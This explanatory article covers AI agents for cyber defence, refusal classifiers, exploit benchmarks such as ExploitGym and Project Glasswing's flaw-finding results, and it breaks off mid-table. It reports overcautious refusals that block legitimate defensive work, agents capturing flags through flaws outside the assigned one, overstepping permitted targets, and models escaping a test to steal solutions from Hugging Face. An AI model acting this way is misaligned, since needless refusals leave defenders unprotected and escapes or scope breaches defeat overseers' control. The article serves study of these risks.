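# AI agents for cyber defence that need attackers' skills

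## Why defenders need the same skills as attackers

A defensive security agent is an AI system that does multi-step security work, such as finding flaws in software or investigating a break-in, for the people who protect a computer system. Security staff did this work by hand or with tools such as scanners long before language models could help. Much of it involves doing what an attacker does, such as looking for weak points, trying to exploit them and reading hostile code. These tasks are dual-use, meaning that they serve defence or attack depending on who does them and against what.

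This overlap is awkward for the companies that build AI models. A model is of little use to a hospital's security team if it refuses everything an attacker might want, but if it helps anyone who claims to be on that team, it will also help people who are lying. The easiest way to judge how much attack and defence have in common is to follow a single flaw.

### One flaw, from discovery to clean-up

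A booking program used by many hospitals might let patients download letters from their doctors. If the program checks that a patient has logged in but not that the letter belongs to that patient, anyone with an account can read anyone's letters. The missing check is a vulnerability even if nobody has used it yet, because the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *vulnerability* as a weakness "that could be exploited or triggered by a threat source".

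Security researchers and attackers can find flaws in a program the same way, by reading its code. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user could use the answer to repair the code or to break in, and the request would read the same either way.

The researcher now has to show that the flaw is real, because a software maker that receives many reports needs evidence. The usual evidence is a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw can be triggered. An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses the flaw to get something, such as other people's data or control of a machine. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a set of 430 test tasks for language models, illustrates the difference with a 2016 flaw in the programming language PHP. An analysis of the flaw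 describes faulty error handling, a proof of concept makes PHP crash, and a published exploit opens a command line on someone else's server.

The gap between a proof of concept and a working exploit varies greatly from flaw to flaw. Saebo and colleagues had three security experts grade each proof of concept from 1 (it shows only that the faulty code can be reached) to 4 (it achieves the attacker's aim, or needs only a trivial change to do so). They then gave proofs of concept to two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) and asked for working exploits. On the 27 level-4 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 15 without the proof of concept and 26 with it, while MiMo V2.6 Pro went from 21 to 26. Neither model succeeded on any of the nine level-1 tasks added for the experiment. The hospital flaw belongs near the top of the scale, because the researcher fetches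 one letter from a second test account, and a thief would need to change little except the target and the number of letters.

The thief tells nobody about the flaw or sells the knowledge, while the researcher reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes only after an agreed time. This is called coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC has handled such reports since 1988, and its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process among a finder, a reporter, the vendor who makes the software, sometimes a coordinator between them, and the deployers who run it. Researchers keep the flaw secret at first because, as CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* explains, knowledge of a flaw can help adversaries when the people running the software have no remedy.

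The vendor adds the missing check and publishes a patch, but each hospital still has to install it. In the meantime, an attacker can study the patch to learn what was broken. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes that people can sometimes build exploits from a public report or a security patch.

To check a fix, the researcher attacks the program again by running the old proof of concept against the new version. The attack should fail while the program keeps working. An attacker can use the same test to find hospitals that have not yet updated. Unlike the researcher, who uses a test copy or a system whose owner has agreed, the attacker runs it on other people's systems without permission.

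Last, each hospital has to find out whether anyone used the flaw before the repair. This is part of incident response, the work of detecting, investigating, containing and repairing a break-in. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) quote the US legal definition of an incident, which depends partly on permission because it covers events that endanger a system or its information "without lawful authority". They write that recovery once took a day or two but now often takes weeks or months. The hospital's investigators search the logs for accounts that opened strangers' letters. If the intruder left a program behind, the investigators do malware analysis, taking the program apart to learn what it does and how it stays on the machine.

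Attackers' and defenders' technical work differs somewhat when it involves malware and logs, since the attacker writes the malware and wipes the logs while the defender reads both. Anthropic's list of cyber uses for its model Claude Fable 5 classifies taking malware apart as benign, and writing malware or tampering with logs as prohibited. The two sides' questions can still sound alike, because an analyst who asks how a piece of malware survives a restart uses the same words as someone who wants to write malware.

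### Attacks with permission

Even a complete attack can be defensive work if the owner consents to it. In a penetration test, an organisation hires people to break into its own systems and report how they did it. The agreement specifies which systems the testers may touch and what they may do. According to Anthropic, the ordinary activities of such tests include gaining access by unexpected means, raising one's privileges, moving from machine to machine and developing exploits. Anthropic distinguishes this work from crime by "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A model given only the technical request has neither piece of information.

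Larger exercises have a red team that plays the attacker and a blue team that defends. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a US competition in which student blue teams protect live systems against professional red teams. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is planning a national system of red and blue AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

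Defenders with the same skills as attackers would still be at a disadvantage. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports an argument by Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC. An exploit either works or fails, and automated tools handle such a clear signal well. Defensive work often lacks a clear signal, and it takes place on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage the defender was trying to prevent. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. This argument leads to a forecast that attacks will outgrow automated defence, but Martin adds that, as of September 2026, no rise in attacks comparable to the record rate of patching had appeared.

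### What a refusal does to an agent

An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, a code base or logs. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits, an agent takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action until the task is done. OpenAI describes models that work alone for hours or days. To respond to the hospital's break-in, an agent might search the logs, find the intruder's program, analyse it, fix the flaw that let the intruder in and test the repair.

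If a chatbot refuses to do the analysis, a human investigator can explain, ask again, call a colleague or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues argue that an agent can do none of these things, and may fail silently, leaving the system exposed while reporting the task as complete. This is an inference, since their data consist of single questions that people typed. A careful engineer can also program an agent to stop and call a human, but that takes time during an attack and works only if the agent detects that it has failed.

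Refusals can arrive late. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) before a refusal ended the task, whereas 863 of 865 refusals with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came immediately. In twelve runs by Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent's workspace already contained a working proof of concept or exploit when the task was blocked. A refusal at that point keeps a defender from finishing the job without preventing the dangerous part of the work.

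### Where a developer can intervene

The earliest point at which a developer can limit a model's attack skills is its training data. A model that has seen little material about attacks should be worse at them, whoever asks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot limited such material when training its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This makes sense for open weights, because a developer cannot screen requests or check accounts on other people's machines. According to *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story, the model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without the measures. The reduction was modest, and the model still beat its predecessor.

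The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that developers struggle to filter every harmful item out of such large training datasets, and that the coding skill that makes a model valuable also helps attackers. Defenders also lose any knowledge that filtering removes. For closed models, whose parameters stay with the developer, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. The developer could train the missing knowledge back in with fairly little compute, while an adversary would need much more.

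Training can also teach a model to refuse. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. Problems arise when a request is neither clearly malicious nor clearly legitimate. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models for the same actions twice, changing only the introduction. All three refused one version and carried out the other.

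Linder and colleagues therefore propose ignoring a request's stated purpose and judging its technical content. They ask how much of an attack the answer would perform, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise it takes, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for it. Scanning a private code base for common flaws contributes little to an attack, writing exploits for those flaws contributes much more, and finding targets on the internet and running the exploits against them is nearly the whole attack. The scheme makes decisions more consistent, but it covers only one request at a time, and Linder and colleagues concede that an attacker can divide a large task into pieces that each look harmless.

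A safeguard classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Most refusals come from these classifiers. Across the seven closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested, the provider's filters, or an automatic switch to a different model, accounted for 5,586 of 5,614 refusals, and the models themselves declined the other 28.

Finally, a developer can check who is behind an account and loosen the other safeguards accordingly. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, all users can search their own source code for flaws, but classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, which Anthropic means to allow, or the validation of exploits. Professionals whose work is blocked can apply for one of three access tiers.

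### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a legitimate request that a model refuses or a classifier blocks, and a false negative is a harmful request that gets an answer. A classifier might score each request for how dangerous it looks and block those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its boundary on the cautious side and calls the range of mostly harmless requests blocked as a result a "safety margin".

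If 1,000 people send the same request, word for word, and ten of them are criminals, the classifier gives all 1,000 requests the same score. Whatever the value of *t*, it either blocks them all, producing 990 false positives, or answers them all, producing ten false negatives. Comparing these counts isn't enough to tell which is worse. Linder and colleagues point out that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, while the value of defensive help builds up across many users.

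Current models tend to refuse either too much or almost nothing. In *CyberDualEval*, five of the seven closed models refused every risky request and also 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models hardly refused at all and completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, answered the fewest safe requests, at 37.6%. Such refusals also held up a real investigation of a break-in in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which then switched to open-weight models.

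The benchmark has no real users, so "safe" and "risky" here describe the content of a request. The experts often disagreed about the grades: two of them chose the same level for a proof of concept only 52.5% of the time, and agreed on safe versus risky 82.4% of the time.

Some of these errors are avoidable. A crude rule that answers every request for analysis and refuses every request for a proof of concept or exploit would correctly answer 73% of the safe requests and refuse all the risky ones. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the ten models at telling the two apart, matched that result almost exactly. Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the less dangerous proofs of concept but only 75.8% of the more dangerous ones. A classifier that assessed content more accurately could refuse fewer safe requests and answer fewer risky ones, but it couldn't separate requests that defenders and attackers phrase identically.

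Beyond that point the developer needs an authorization signal, which is evidence that the work is permitted. A sentence in the prompt is the easiest signal to provide, but someone without permission can write the same sentence. Saebo and colleagues added short statements of context to 50 tasks and ran them on five models. Three models' responses hardly changed, but Opus 5.5 answered fewer of the safe requests than before, and GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the risky ones.

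Stronger evidence has to come from outside the prompt: a verified identity, proof that the user's organisation controls the target, or a signed test agreement that names the systems in scope. With this evidence, the developer can sort the 1,000 identical requests into groups and set a different *t* for each. The sorting is only as reliable as the checks on the evidence, so a criminal who steals a verified account gets the looser threshold.

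## What tests show about AI at security tasks: ExploitGym and other benchmarks

How much harm a wrong decision does depends on how capable the model is. If a model can barely write an exploit, it does little harm by answering a criminal or refusing a defender. Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking them. Many security benchmarks borrow their format from capture-the-flag hacking contests, in which organisers hide a secret string, the flag, in a weak system and contestants submit it to prove that they broke in. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on such challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. Contest puzzles tend to be small and artificial, so several newer benchmarks use flaws from real software.

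### How ExploitGym works

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs and libraries, such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Academics designed the benchmark. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all have staff among the co-authors, commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments.

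The agent's task is to turn an input that triggers a known flaw into an exploit that runs code with privileges the agent should not have. It receives the source code, a written description of the flaw and the triggering input, which is roughly the proof of concept a researcher would send to a software maker. By default it doesn't receive the patch, which would reveal the cause. It also gets a running copy of the program on a separate machine, which it can attack repeatedly and reset whenever an attempt goes wrong.

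Each target holds a freshly generated flag that the agent can reach only by gaining those privileges. Capturing the flag counts only if the agent exploited the flaw in the task, rather than using an easier flaw nearby or an already published exploit. A second AI agent judges this by reading the record of the run.

To check the AI judges, two of the researchers labelled 58 runs by hand. A judge built on GPT-5.5 matched their labels on all 58, and one built on Claude Opus 4.6 matched on 56. In both of its errors, the Claude judge passed an exploit that had used the wrong flaw. Both judges assessed most runs, and a human settled disagreements. Only the Claude judge assessed the runs of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so the totals for those two models may be slightly too high.

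Each agent had one attempt and two hours per task. In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues turned off standard defences, such as placing a program's parts at random locations in memory so that an attacker can't predict where they are. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Successes with standard defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
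| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

The best score was 157 out of 898, or about 17%. The defences stopped most of the exploits, reducing successes across all seven models from 369 to 69. Still, real programs rely on these protections, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each got past them more than twenty times. These two were also the only models to solve more than one kernel task. Kernel exploits are harder to write because other processes keep changing the memory, some flaws depend on exact timing, and a crash leaves few clues about what went wrong.

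GPT-5.5's runs cost an average of $34.55 per task, including failures. The total comes to roughly $260 for each of its 120 working exploits.

In 69 runs by Mythos Preview and 90 by GPT-5.5, the agent took control of the target and captured the flag, but through a flaw other than the one in the task. Usually it had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally it decided that the given flaw wouldn't work and looked for new ones. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign of ability but don't count it as success, because a defender assessing a particular flaw needs to know how serious that one is. In a real penetration test, this could also breach the agreement if the client had permitted work on one component and the agent got in through another.

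A model's score can depend on its persistence and the time limit as well as its skill. Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, because it often concluded that a flaw was impossible to exploit and stopped early. When the researchers extended the limit to six hours for two of the models, Opus 4.6 had almost all its successes within the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding new ones well after the second hour. With the longer runs included, the models solved 239 tasks between them.

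### Scores since May 2026

OpenAI has since trained models specifically for security work. It released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives its ExploitGym score as 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. If that score covers all 898 tasks, GPT-6 Cyber solved about 435, nearly twice as many as all the models in the May paper put together. OpenAI's tests may have used different time limits or instructions from those in the paper, so the exact size of the jump is uncertain, but such differences are unlikely to account for all of it.

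The general-purpose model, Astra, is not far behind the specialised GPT-6 Cyber. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the Italian consultancy noze, puts Astra at 42.4% on ExploitGym. OpenAI also tested whether models could find flaws in web applications without seeing the source code. GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% and Astra 32.0%. Most of the skill was present before the specialised training, so a company couldn't keep exploit-writing from the public just by keeping the cyber version private.

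*CyberGym* (2025), an older benchmark, tests an earlier step. It contains 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. The agent gets a description of the flaw and the unpatched code, and it succeeds if it writes an input that triggers the flaw, even if it doesn't take control of anything. The best agents succeeded on about 20% of the flaws in 2025. Mythos Preview reportedly reached 83.1% in April 2026, and CyberMaterial, a security news site, reports 85.6% for an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that June, up from 81.8% for its preview version.

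Mythos Preview's two results suggest that exploiting a flaw was still much harder than triggering it that spring. Many of ExploitGym's 520 tasks on ordinary programs reuse flaws from *CyberGym*, and Mythos Preview solved only 107 of the 520, or about 21%, even with the defences off and a trigger supplied. This gives some support to a safeguard that lets a defender confirm a flaw but blocks exploitation. That support weakens as exploit scores rise, because a more capable model needs less help to turn a trigger into an exploit.

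### Attacks on whole networks

An exploit is one part of a break-in. An intruder also has to find a way in, steal passwords, move between machines and work out where the valuable data is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures these skills with cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent attacks from start to finish.

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. Human professionals need about 20 hours to finish it, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished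 the range in six of ten runs. That version also completed three of ten runs on a range that simulates an industrial control system, which no earlier model had solved.

AISI had planted weak routes in its earlier ranges. It spent five months with the security company SpecterOps building the next one, Zero Energy, a network that followed many good defensive practices and had no planted way in. The NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models got in on every completed run, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

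*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but needed 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

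Twelve successes in a row is a small sample. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of producing that streak. All twelve attacks were also on the same network, so they are better evidence of how reliably the model can breach that network than of how many other companies' networks it could breach.

Results on real products are more mixed. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these solutions used previously unknown flaws, which Irregular is reporting to the makers. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular concludes that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

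Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions don't match the results well. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Sol's rate rose slightly with difficulty, from 14% to 17%. Human experts' judgment of difficulty seems to be a poor guide to which challenges a model can solve, at least below the top difficulty group. This is a problem for a developer that wants to allow easy requests and block hard ones.

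### Patching, alerts and investigations

Patches are harder to grade than exploits, because deleting the vulnerable feature would also stop the attack, so the grader has to check that the program still works. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tries to test the whole process with 920 cases in which an agent has to find a flaw in a real code base, prove that it exists and write a patch. The benchmark checks the patched program with tests written by the software's developers. These tests have to cover the code around the flaw, and the paper calls ensuring this a significant challenge at scale. A patch can also pass every test and still break something that no test covers.

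The best-known contest in automatic patching is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source software, and the finalists' systems had to find and repair them without human help. DARPA reported in August 2025 that the systems had found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. These figures don't measure any one model, because they combine the results of several teams, each of which had built elaborate software around its language models.

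Patching, at least, has plenty of benchmarks. Wang and colleagues compare ExploitGym with eleven earlier benchmarks, only four of which include exploitation. The other seven cover tasks such as reproducing flaws, patching them or writing secure code. None of the eleven covers what happens after an attacker has got in, though a list of the benchmarks most similar to ExploitGym wouldn't necessarily include such tests.

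Work after a break-in begins with alert triage, sorting security software's warnings into real threats and false alarms. Suppose a company gets 10,000 alerts a day, of which ten are real. An agent that dismisses every alert is right 99.9% of the time but misses every real threat. A second agent catches all ten but wrongly passes on 1% of the harmless alerts, so human analysts receive about 110 cases, 100 of them false alarms. A single accuracy figure would rank the first agent higher. A fair test has to count misses and false alarms separately and weight each by the harm it does, which varies between organisations.

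Investigations are also hard to use as tests because the right answer may be unknown. The examiner knows every step the intruder took in a simulated break-in, but after a real one nobody can be sure that the investigators found everything, so there is no complete answer to mark an agent against. Even a correct finding leaves decisions about what to shut down and for how long. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake as saying that "all offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems". Benchmark designers can put a technical problem in a container on a laptop, but it is much harder for them to include a hospital manager who won't allow patient records to go offline.

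Researchers therefore measure attack better than defence. It is less clear whether models are also better *at* attack, because a 48.5% score on ExploitGym cannot be compared directly with a patching score from a different set of flaws. Some attack scores also measure defensive work, since a security team has to reproduce the flaws reported to it, and an exploit shows the team which ones to repair first. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) goes further and criticises AI developers for avoiding offensive skills, when human defenders have long relied on penetration tests. The argument is convincing for finding and checking flaws. It is weaker for triage, where knowing how attackers work helps, but much of the difficulty lies in knowing what is normal on a particular network.

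Defenders also need an agent that stays within its permitted targets. 凤凰网 reports that in OpenAI's tests of this, GPT-6 Cyber avoided overstepping in 99.93% of cases without special instructions and in all cases with instructions. The figure for the previous cyber model was 94.49%. In 10,000 similar cases, the newer model would overstep about seven times and the older one about 550 times. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents staying within permitted targets as a main purpose of the model's training, so the test resembles what the model practised, and performance on an unfamiliar network could be worse.

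### Removing attack material from training

Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is a rare public test of whether a developer can remove attack skill from a model. Filtering lowered the model's score on Moonshot's hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, according to press accounts of the release, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the gain. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. That would slow an attacker somewhat, but someone who can rerun the model at little cost might hardly notice.

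The effect is probably small because much of the skill doesn't come from attack material. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes Mythos Preview's strength in security directly to its general coding ability, since a model that understands complex software can also find its flaws. K3.1 Pro's large improvement over its predecessor fits this explanation, as does the fairly small gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber. If it is right, a developer could remove much more of the attack skill only by making the model worse at programming, and therefore at patching.

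The hacking test doesn't measure how the filtering affected the model's defensive skills. To find out, Moonshot would have to run the filtered and unfiltered versions on defensive tasks as well, such as repairing flaws, explaining what a piece of malware does or reconstructing a break-in from logs. If both versions did equally well on these, the filtering would have achieved a small gain, cutting attack skill by 9.5 points without hurting defenders. If defensive scores fell by the same amount, it would have made the model less useful to everybody without changing the balance between attackers and defenders. Malware analysis seems the most likely to suffer, because models often learn to recognise malicious code from text that describes how such code works.

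### Why the scores may not carry over to real attacks

Most of the flaws in ExploitGym and CyberGym are public, so descriptions of them may be in a model's training data. OpenAI met a related problem with another test, ExploitBench, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. According to noze, OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, and Astra then scored 39.0%. Memory of older flaws may explain part of the difference, but the newer flaws could also be harder. ExploitGym is partly protected against memorisation because complete exploits for most of its flaws aren't widely available. For the same reason, nobody knows how many of its tasks are possible, so the highest achievable score may be well below 100%.

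A model can also cheat more directly, so a score is only meaningful if the testers check how the model got it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, describes how OpenAI's models escaped from an ExploitGym test in July 2026 and stole solutions from Hugging Face's systems.

Most of these tests also lack an opponent. In ExploitGym nobody watches the target, and an agent whose attempt crashes the program can reset it and try again. On a company's live system, the crash might set off an alert, and someone could then cut the connection or fix the flaw. Irregular did test evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, and it was the one area where the newer model barely improved. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though the average score on Irregular's long attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. Defenders who monitor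 their systems may therefore have a larger advantage than the headline scores suggest. But this evidence comes from only one set of tasks, and many organisations have nobody monitoring their systems overnight.

AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards off, and Wang and colleagues obtained access without the usual filters through OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for approved researchers. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, although some trained refusals remained. GPT-5.4 declined 36 of the ExploitGym tasks and GLM-5.1 declined 23. The scores show what an approved user, or an attacker with a complete bypass, could achieve, and an ordinary customer would achieve less. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its collection of attempted cyber bypasses, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

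Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on. In 88.2% of cases, the filters blocked the agent before it used any tools. In the rest, it got through an average of 4.4 requests and was still exploring when the filters stopped it. It produced no exploits in any of the cases. A defender with an ordinary account who was trying to find out whether a reported flaw was serious would have got the same result.

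## Finding flaws in real software at scale: Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried choosing a model's users instead of filtering their requests. It kept Claude Mythos Preview off general release and gave it to organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model led the ExploitGym results a month later. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

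### The case for a head start

Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos Preview soon, perhaps without strong safeguards. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards that could reliably prevent severe misuse of such a model. A restricted release would give defenders time to fix their software before attackers had an equally good tool.

This works for a given flaw only if someone finds it, the developers write a fix and users install it before attackers get a comparable model. If a hospital hasn't updated its booking program by then, the head start hasn't protected its patients, and the published patch may even have helped an attacker.

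On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the programme once they met its security requirements. The new group covered industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

In August Anthropic began running a successor, Claude Mythos 5, for business customers outside the programme. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), these customers can have the model scan their code for flaws and suggest fixes, but can't give it other instructions. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source security. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic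 merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals in October.

### The first month's results

Anthropic's update of 22 May contains two sets of results, which cover different software and were checked in different ways. In the first, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity (the top two of four grades), an average of about 200 each. Anthropic reports no outside check of this total in the update.

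Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were high or critical severity. Only those 400 can be compared with the 10,000. Its team considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the better model may not explain the whole increase.

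For the second set of results, Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which have public code and often depend on volunteers. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that no one has checked yet.

Six outside security firms then checked 1,752 of the 6,202, with Anthropic checking a small number itself. Of the 1,752, the reviewers judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical severity. About three in ten of the real flaws were therefore less serious than the model had estimated.

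The 90.6% applies only to candidates that the model rated as serious. Reviewers had barely started on the other 16,817. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives 1,726 confirmed flaws of all severities at that point, only 139 more than in the high and critical group. Anthropic projected that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be both real and serious, which assumes that the unchecked candidates are as likely to be so as the checked ones.

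One of the serious findings was a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that would let an attacker forge certificates, for example to run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

### Doubts about quality and severity

By 2 November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic (2026) explains on its public dashboard that this figure includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the people who maintain the code are unlikely to fix. The figure measures how often the model is right that a bug exists, so the share of findings that lead to a useful repair must be lower.

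The dashboard also compares the severity grades that Claude models and the firms gave to 1,868 findings. The grades matched exactly in 88.0% of cases, but the firms kept the critical grade for only 170 of the 302 findings Claude had rated critical and lowered it for the other 132.

Most of those 132 dropped only to high. If high and critical count as one group, the firms kept 96% of Claude's serious ratings, compared with 69% of the real flaws in May. The models may have become better at grading, but selection probably explains part of the change. The November comparison covers only findings that Anthropic had reported or planned to report. Anthropic puts serious flaws first, so findings that a firm downgraded were less likely to be included.

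The firms don't check every report. Maintainers can ask for findings that nobody has reviewed, and in October Anthropic made this a regular service called OSS Scanner. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company did so because it had more than 29,000 candidates and had managed to review only about 6,000. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service suits projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

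Early results from one such project were poor. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34, he found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, while nine still awaited a verdict. This doesn't contradict the 94.2%, which covers only findings that a firm has reviewed, and curl is a single project. But it does show that the faster route, which skips that review, shifts the burden of false alarms from Anthropic to the maintainer.

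### Why fixing became the slow step

Mythos Preview made finding flaws much easier, but most of the later work still depended on people. Before Anthropic sends a reviewed report, a firm or Anthropic itself reproduces the flaw, grades it again, looks for an existing fix and writes up the details. The maintainers then have to understand the report, design a change that doesn't break something else, and release it. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the new version.

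By 22 May Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number. Many reports were still well within the 90 days that its policy gave maintainers before publication. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. The reports were also adding to the load on maintainers who already had too many reports to handle. Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average probably covers only flaws that already had patches, which would leave out the slowest cases.

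Companies can patch their own code much faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Opus 4.7 was publicly available and far weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. These customers were faster largely because they controlled the code and had paid staff to change it.

### The backlog by November

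The May figure of 75 covers only serious flaws, so it can't be compared directly with the later totals, which cover all severities. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the dashboard's May counts for all severities, including 97 patches. Anthropic's count of patches had risen to 629 by 2 November.

| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
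|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
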